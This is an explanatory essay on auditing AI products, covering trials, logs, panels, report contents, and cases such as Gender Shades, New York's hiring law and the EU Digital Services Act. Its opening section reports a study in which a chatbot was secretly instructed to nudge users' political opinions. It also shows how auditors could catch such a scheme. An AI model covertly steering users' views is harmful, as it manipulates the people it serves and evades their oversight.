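CCDH later checked whether the images of children in its sample were still online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of them were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that some remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. Few audits include such a check, though it takes little work and gives the public more information than a company's statement that it has dealt with the problem.

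### One open argument against eight weeks of hints

Researchers can run a trial to find out how a product's answers affect the people who read them. They assign people at random to different versions of the product and compare the groups afterwards. Grading the answers alone doesn't measure these effects.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could change users' opinions by secretly instructing its chatbot to do so. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The study's topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

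- In the stealth group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of basic income, but only where the conversation offered a natural opening and at most once per session.
- The control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point for the hints and 21 for the conversation. The plausible range for the hints was −1.6 to 3.7 points, so they may have had no effect on that question.

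The hints often failed to reach people. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, a third of the group had come across the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% had still never seen a hint.

People who did see a hint were not much more persuaded. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for this group, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The median hint had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

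Timing may explain part of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hint might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for a hint in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099. But those people had chosen what to talk about, so they may differ from the others in ways other than timing.

Several features of the trial probably made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, and few Americans have firm views on basic income. Other features made it harder, because participants knew they were in a study and the chatbot's instruction was deliberately mild. A company could also train a model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try.

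An effect measured in a staged conversation, as in the trial, is not the effect of a product, so an auditor also needs to know how often such conversations happen. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. The number would be much larger across all users, and the people who ask may be the ones most open to an answer, but a headline figure of 21 points clearly doesn't apply to everyone who uses a chatbot.

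The result is somewhat reassuring about hidden persuasion. The stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to recommend it, though both groups used it about as much. Velez and colleagues add that an outside auditor could catch such a scheme by regularly sending a chatbot the same prompts and checking whether its answers become more political.

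A trial's results can depend on its comparison group. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the team that built an AI voter guide tested it on 2,474 voters and compared them with people who used whatever source they preferred. Users of the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared their chatbot with a traditional digital voter guide, which better isolates what the AI itself contributes. People who say they intend to vote may not do so, so a stronger study would check voting records.

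### Logs, complaints and the people affected

Trials are expensive, and nobody should deliberately expose applicants to a suspected harm to measure it. Auditors therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spot:

| Method | What the auditor of the hypothetical assistant could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Whether the ranking changes which applicants get interviews | Costly; some harms are unethical to test |
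| Long-term user study | Whether recruiters rely on the ranking more as months pass | People drop out |
| Log analysis | How often the chat gives a wrong salary | Silent about what the applicant did next |
| Complaints | Kinds of fault that nobody had thought of | Most people who suffer harm never complain |
| Interviews | Why applicants gave up, and what a mistake cost them | Too few people to estimate a rate |
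| Panel of affected people | Which harms matter most, and whether a repair is good enough | Members may not resemble other applicants |

Dropouts can distort the results of a long-term study even if it starts with a random sample. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, 2,566 of 3,160 people (81%) completed the final survey. If the people a product annoys most leave first, the results from those who remain will make it look better than it is. An auditor should compare dropout rates between groups and try to interview some of the people who left.

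Complaints help auditors discover faults but are a poor measure of how many people were affected. Suppose five applicants complain that the hypothetical assistant quoted the wrong salary. If one misled applicant in ten complains, the assistant misled 50 people. If one in 100 does, it misled 500. The auditor can estimate the number by checking a random sample of chats against the firm's pay records. The share who complain probably also varies between groups, since an applicant with limited English may not know how to object or realise that the answer was wrong.

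Interviews can explain behaviour recorded in the logs. The logs might show that some applicants asked the same question three times and then left. One of them might say in an interview that the assistant kept using the word "remuneration", so she assumed the job paid nothing extra for night shifts and applied elsewhere. Mökander and colleagues recommend this kind of qualitative work alongside quantitative analysis. One reason, given by Solaiman and colleagues, is that numerical tests can oversimplify, especially for people at the margins of society.

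A panel gives the people affected some influence over the audit as well as a chance to describe their experience. For the hypothetical assistant, the auditor might recruit and pay 12 people, including some over 55, some who have taken career breaks and some who write in a second language. They would meet before the auditor finalizes the list of tests, again when the results come in, and again when the firm proposes repairs. The auditor would answer each of their recommendations in writing.

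Twelve people can't represent thousands of applicants, so a vote of nine to three can't show how common an opinion is. A panel is useful because its members can raise questions the auditor had not planned to examine. For instance, they might object less to the ranking than to having no way to correct a CV that the assistant has misread.

The most common failure is to consult people only after making all the decisions. If the panel met once, a week before the report came out, and no test or conclusion changed as a result, the auditor was probably looking for approval.

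### Trials before release and monitoring after it

Before release, a builder can try the product in a sandbox, a controlled setting where mistakes don't reach the public. Mökander and colleagues also recommend ethical foresight analysis, a structured attempt to predict a technology's effects, because people outside the sandbox will behave in ways the builder didn't expect.

The hypothetical staffing firm could first run its assistant for three months without showing recruiters its rankings. The assistant would rank every applicant while recruiters worked as before. The auditor could then calculate impact ratios for real applicants without the rankings affecting who gets hired. The auditor couldn't learn from this trial how recruiters will react to a ranking, though.

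To find that out, the firm could run a small trial on its own staff. Suppose it has 200 vacancies. Recruiters see the ranking for 100 of them, chosen at random, and get the CVs in random order for the other 100. If applicants in the bottom half of the ranking get an interview 2% of the time when recruiters can see it and 9% when they can't, the ranking has cut those applicants' chances by more than three-quarters. Whether this is a harm depends on how good they were, so the auditor should also compare how well the interviews went.

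After release, a program can recalculate the impact ratio every month, but one month's data can miss a real disparity, and repeated tests can produce false alarms. With 100 applicants a month in each group and true selection rates of 30% and 22.5%, a single month's data has only about a 23% chance of producing a z-score above 1.96. With ten months of data combined, the chance is about 97%. A fair assistant would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly tests (1 − 0.95¹²). The firm could use running totals and a stricter threshold, such as a z-score of about 2.9 for 12 separate tests.

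A ratio can't detect every failure, so the monitoring should also include other checks, such as a fixed set of chat questions with known answers and a person who reads a few random conversations every week. Mökander and colleagues propose that the auditor check that such a plan exists and that the firm has a procedure for reporting and limiting each type of failure.

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to act on it. The hypothetical firm's plan could name one manager who must switch off the ranking within two working days of a confirmed alarm, and the auditor could test this arrangement by raising a false alarm. If the alarm sits unread in a shared inbox for a week, the monitoring does not make applicants any safer.

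### Tracing a social change to one product

Some of the effects people worry about most are changes in a whole society, which are much harder to attribute to a product than a skewed shortlist is. Mökander and colleagues give the example of Facebook, whose effect on political polarisation researchers have struggled to determine despite years of work. They suggest that legislators may have to define, case by case, which indirect effects count.

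Advanced Television reports Reuters Institute survey figures showing that trust in news has fallen to 37%, the lowest since 2015, while the share of people who use chatbots for news has reached 10% and is growing. These trends don't establish that chatbots are damaging trust, though they are consistent with it. Nine out of ten respondents don't use chatbots for news, and trust could have fallen because of politics, social media or the news organisations themselves. People may also have turned to chatbots because they had already lost trust in the news.

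Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. But to detect a shift of 1 percentage point with 80% power, their trial would have needed about 37,000 people instead of 2,566. An auditor of a single product is unlikely to be able to afford a trial of that size.

It is easier to tell whether a product caused an effect when it is introduced in different places at different times. Suppose the hypothetical staffing firm wants to know whether the assistant's adverts discourage women from applying. It could introduce the assistant at ten branches in random order, one a month, and compare the share of applicants who are women at branches with and without it. If the share drops at each branch soon after the assistant is introduced, the adverts are a likely cause. Auditors can't make this comparison for a chatbot that people everywhere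 already use.

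## Reporting the findings and getting problems fixed

Auditing the hypothetical recruitment assistant helps applicants only once the staffing firm or the developer changes something in response. A clear report makes those changes easier, and makes it harder for the firm to claim more in its advertising than the auditor found.

### What the report has to contain

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The scope should list what the auditor left out and why, since omitting a harm for lack of budget is different from omitting it because the company refused to discuss it. The reasoning should be detailed enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. They also suggest that lead auditors might sign their findings, because requiring signatures has improved results in financial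 auditing.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned similar advice into a template, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten specialists. They then used it to score 20 published evaluation reports on leading AI systems. Under each heading, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

| Heading on the audit card | What the auditor reports | Average score |
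|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | System version, parts tested, purpose, exclusions, when the result expires | 1.25 |
| How | The method and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see; their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How somebody chose and paid the auditors; conflicts of interest; secrecy agreements | 0.15 |
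| Review and communication | Who checked the work, where to report an error, who gets which results | 1.10 |

Throughout the card, auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations.

The 20 reports scored lowest on the information a sceptical reader most needs. Only seven gave any details of access or resources, and none gave criteria for when its results would be out of date. One interviewee attributed such gaps to lack of time and a belief that technical detail is enough. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining why it had not been reviewed. The three-point scale is also coarse, but neither limitation easily explains an average of 0.15 for integrity.

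An ethical audit also needs the standard by which the auditor decides that a result is bad, and the company's reply. The card doesn't list either separately. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and add evidence at set points, and would print its objections with the auditor's answers where appropriate. This is fair, but it gives the company a chance to persuade the auditor to soften the wording. The auditor should keep a dated copy of the draft so that a reviewer can see what changed after the company read it.

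### A sample finding

Here is how one finding about the hypothetical recruitment assistant might look.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding 3 | The assistant shortlists applicants with a two-year career break less often than matching applicants without one |
| Criterion | The firm and the panel of applicants agreed before testing that a gap above 3 percentage points needs repair |
| System tested | Test copy, instruction set 14, one fixed model version, 2–13 November 2026 |
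| Method | 1,200 pairs of CVs from 24 occupations, with equal skills and experience; the applicant without the break is two years younger |
| Result | Shortlisted: 360 without the break (30%) and 276 with it (23%). In 132 pairs only the applicant without the break got through, and in 48 pairs only the one with it. Gap: 7.0 points (95% range 4.8 to 9.2) |
| Likely cause | The firm's instruction to "favour steady employment". Without it, the gap was 2.0 points (0.0 to 4.0) |
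| Access | Test copy, instructions and a year of coded rankings; nothing about the model's training |
| Assurance | Strong for the gap in the test copy; weak for how much of it comes from the model |
| Taken on trust | That the firm's log of instruction changes is complete |
| Not tested | Longer breaks; whether the reason for the break matters |
| Recommendation | Delete the instruction within 14 days, pay for a retest, and have recruiters reread rejected CVs that show a break |
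| Firm's response | Will delete the instruction and pay for the retest. Refuses the rereading as too costly |
| Expires | When the model or the ranking instructions change, or on 13 November 2027 |

The two counts of mismatched pairs let a reader check the range. If they are b and c, and n is the number of pairs, then

range = (b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

= 7.0 ± 2.2 percentage points

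The whole range lies above the agreed limit of 3 points, so the firm can't dismiss the finding as chance. It could still argue that part of the gap comes from the two-year age difference, so the auditor reports that difference.

### Who gets which version

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, which the company could write as long as the auditor attests that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

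Mökander and colleagues recommend different disclosure rules for different types of audit. The developer's directors get a frank governance report, which usually stays private so that staff will speak more openly, knowing a journalist won't read the transcript. Regulators and the companies that build on the model get reports written for them. The results of an application audit should be public and easy to find. But the same chapter credits governance audits with preventing cover-ups because companies have to publish the results, a benefit that a private report can't provide.

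For the hypothetical staffing firm, the choices might be:

- The directors get everything, because they can order repairs and should not be able to plead ignorance later.
- Client employers get every finding about rankings, with the methods, since they hire from the shortlists.
- The developer gets the invented CVs, the prompts and the results, but no real applicant's data.
- Applicants get the public report and a one-page summary in plain language, including how to ask a person to look at their application again.

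The public version should leave out personal data and, for a fixed period of perhaps 90 days, instructions for making the chat leak a CV. The delay would give the firm time to close the leak without letting it hide the finding for good. The finding about career breaks needs no such delay, though the firm's lawyers may object to its release because anyone who sues could use the published gap as evidence.

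### Passing results between the layers

In the scheme of Mökander and colleagues, the application auditor uses the model auditor's results as a guide and logs what the product did. The developer should then use those logs to revise the model and its documentation. The governance auditor checks whether the developer has a working procedure for receiving such feedback.

The career-break finding shows where this can fail. The hypothetical developer knew from its own test that the model preferred the CV without a break in 69% of pairs. If it had told the staffing firm, the firm might never have written its instruction about steady employment, and the firm's auditor would have tested career breaks first. The firm's auditor can also tell the developer that a small gap may remain even without the instruction. The developer's next governance auditor can then ask who read that message and what they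 did about it.

Nobody has to send or read these messages unless a contract requires it, and confidentiality agreements may forbid sharing them. So the staffing firm should ask for a clause that lets its auditor exchange findings with the developer's auditor.

When auditors cite a figure from another audit, they also need to report how it was measured. The 69% comes from a forced choice between two CVs, whereas the 7 points is a difference in shortlisting rates. Both point in the same direction, but presenting them as measurements of the same quantity would make the assistant look much worse or much better than it is.

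### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse when its conditions no longer hold. Information security and aviation already have versions of this rule, but AI systems change more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change must be to make a finding lapse.

An auditor can avoid part of that problem by tying each finding to the changes that would affect it. For the hypothetical assistant:

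| Change | What it does to the findings |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Ends all results about rankings, adverts and chat |
| The firm edits its ranking instructions | Ends the ranking results only |
| The firm moves its pay records to a new database | Ends the results on salary answers |
| The firm starts recruiting nurses | Ends nothing, but no ranking result covers nurses |
| Each recruiter gets twice as many vacancies | Ends the finding on how often recruiters open rejected CVs |

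An expired report should stay online, clearly labeled as expired. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring software. Some employers published the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 25 audit reports for 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024.

### From a promise to a repair

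Deleting the instruction about steady employment would probably shrink the gap, but the firm couldn't yet say it had fixed the fault, because the range without the instruction reaches 4.0 points, above the limit of 3. If the gap stayed at 2.0 points in a larger test, the auditor would need about 4,700 pairs to bring the top of the range down to 3.

Applicants already rejected because of the assistant's rankings need a separate remedy. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 CVs it ranks in a year show a two-year break. If it ranks real CVs as it ranked the test ones, a 7-point gap means that about 700 people missed a shortlist they would otherwise have reached. The firm has their names and could ask recruiters to reread the CVs, at least for vacancies that are still open. The firm refused because of the cost, and the public report should include that refusal next to the estimate.

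Someone also has to check later whether the problems were fixed. When Fairwork checked on the data-labelling company Sama, for example, it couldn't confirm several of the promised changes. Governments need follow-up checks too. In 2026, New York's State Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out the recommendations of a 2023 audit of its agencies' use of AI, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

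### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The clearest evidence that an audit can change a product comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which showed that gender classification software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' software in August 2018 on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

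Within seven months of the audit, all three named companies had released new versions. Error rates in these versions were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women and 5.7 to 8.3 points lower overall. Amazon still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos 22.5%.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after test, because general progress in the industry should have helped those two companies too. But it falls short of a full experiment, because nobody had measured them at the start and their trend is unknown. The named companies also knew which photographs they had failed on and could have tuned their software to those photographs. The audit still seems likely to have caused much of the change, because the change came quickly and the other two companies lagged far behind.

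The fault was also easy to act on. Customers could compare companies by a single error rate, and each company could retrain its software without giving up any sales.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers in New York City to have certain hiring software independently audited every year for race and sex bias. They must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law sets no limit on how much bias an audit may find, and it doesn't require anyone to fix it.

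For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the documents on the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. The employers came mostly from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

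The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself which duties it has. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, thinks the law doesn't apply or is hiding a bad result. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

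The hypothetical staffing firm could make the same argument by pointing out that its recruiters make the final decisions. The argument would be weak, because recruiters never open most of the CVs they reject, but nobody outside the firm can see the logs that show this.

In the reports that employers did publish, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates, were below the four-fifths mark. In a companion study, people who work for audit companies said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold unfavorable reports. At $1,500 a day, an employer risks at most $547,500 a year for withholding a report, while a discrimination lawsuit over a published one could cost much more.

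Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below four-fifths. This figure counts audits, while the earlier study's nine in 386 counts individual ratios, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, as the earlier study suggests, an audit with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one low ratio.

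Missing data matters more than either figure. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Suppose that a group has 100 known applicants, of whom 30 reach the shortlist, and that the best-placed group also has a rate of 30%. The impact ratio is 1.00. If another 50 applicants gave no ethnicity, the group's true rate could be anywhere between two extremes:

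lowest rate = 30 / (100 + 50) = 20%, a ratio of 0.67

highest rate = (30 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 53%, a ratio of 1.78

When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths in the worst case, where every missing applicant belonged to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a report that gives a single ratio.

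A few auditors used artificial test data that had little to do with hiring. In one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer can rely on an audit whose data includes few or none of its own applicants.

The State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency in charge had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached it. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations,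 including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that its design makes this impossible to determine. They did find one change in behaviour. An employer told them that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere. It is unclear whether applicants in New York are better off with that employer's human recruiters, who do not have to be audited.

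### Platforms and chatbots

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms have published yearly audit reports since late 2024, and ChatGPT will be subject to the same requirement. Companies must respond to the auditors' recommendations, which makes it easier to track whether problems get fixed than under New York's law. A reader can take a recommendation from one year, find the company's response and check the next year's report for the result. If the same recommendation appears for a third year, the company has probably decided not to fix the problem.

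The Commission fined Temu and AliExpress after its own investigations. The fines show that a regulator can make neglect expensive, but not that the auditors' reports led a platform to change anything.

Changes to generative AI products after an audit are easier to find than evidence that the audit caused them. The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT is the strongest example, but OpenAI might have made some of the changes anyway in the three years the investigation took. The drop in Google's AI summaries on politics and the better news answers in the BBC's second round of tests could also have had other causes.

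None of these cases has a comparison group like Amazon and Kairos. An auditor could create one for minor faults. Suppose the auditor finds 40, publishes 20 chosen at random and holds back the rest for three months. If the company repairs 15 of the published faults and five of the others in that time, publication very probably led to more repairs. Auditors should not hold back a fault that could seriously hurt someone in the meantime.

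### Why some audits get results

| Case | Publicity | Duty to act | Standard | Enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Companies named | None | Error rate on one set of photographs | None | New versions within seven months |
| Local Law 144 | Reports scattered over employers' websites | To publish and notify only | None for the result | City agency that waited for complaints | Few reports; effect on discrimination unknown |
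| Digital Services Act | Published reports and replies | To answer recommendations within a month | Often the company's own benchmarks | Commission, with fines up to 6% of turnover | Fines after separate investigations; effect of the audits unclear |
| Canadian investigation of ChatGPT | Published report | To report quarterly on promises | Privacy law | Four regulators; the federal one can only recommend | Several changes, after OpenAI had retired the models |

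Gender Shades got results without a legal duty or an enforcer, so neither is always necessary. New York's law achieved little because it only required companies to publish their audits, and hardly anyone checked whether they did. The four cases differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. A reasonable guess is that publicity is enough when the fault is easy to measure, the repair is cheap and customers can go elsewhere. If the repair costs the company money every month, as it would if recruiters had to read every CV, somebody probably has to force the company to make it.

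Nobody can fine the hypothetical staffing firm for ignoring most of its audit, but its largest clients could put similar pressure on it. Their contracts could let them suspend payment if a serious finding is unresolved after 90 days.

### Do audits give cover to harmful systems?

Critics say that companies can use a respectable-looking audit to protect a bad product, a practice researchers call audit washing. Gerchick and colleagues found examples that fit this description. One auditor marked tools as "passed" on various standards even though most applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. A software vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was free from any bias, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. CDT has the same worry about outside assessment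 in general.

A clean audit result can also distract from the question of whether the product should exist. The companies audited in Gender Shades made their software better at guessing a stranger's gender. That helped darker-skinned women whom it had misclassified, but not people who object to software guessing their gender at all.

Wright and colleagues add that New York's law relies on the job applicants it should protect to find the audit, understand it and avoid employers with biased software. The students had training but still usually failed to find the documents, after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of a report. Someone who applied for 50 jobs and spent half an hour on each employer's website would need 25 hours. An applicant who did find a bad result could mostly just decline to apply, because employers must offer another form of assessment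 only if some other law requires it.

Mökander and colleagues reply that an audit that is insufficient on its own can still be a useful addition to other safeguards, and that it reveals hidden choices. Gerchick and colleagues seem to agree, since they respond to the failures in New York with ten recommendations for better audit laws. They say employers should send every audit to a public register, keep old audits online, use a standard machine-readable format and cover more characteristics than race and sex.

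The history of Local Law 144 partly supports them. Critics could calculate how much the missing data might hide only because the law required auditors to report how many applicants were missing. An audit gives a company little protection from criticism if hostile readers can redo the calculations, but much more if the company publishes a certificate and withholds the findings. The reply is therefore weakest for private governance audits.

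More disclosure doesn't lighten the burden on applicants, though, because it gives them more to read. A regulator who reads the reports and can order fixes would lighten it, and so would a duty on the employer to stop using a tool that fails an agreed limit. Without either, the hypothetical staffing firm's contract with its auditor can at least forbid the words "passed" and "bias-free" in advertising, and require any advert that mentions the audit to link to the unresolved findings.
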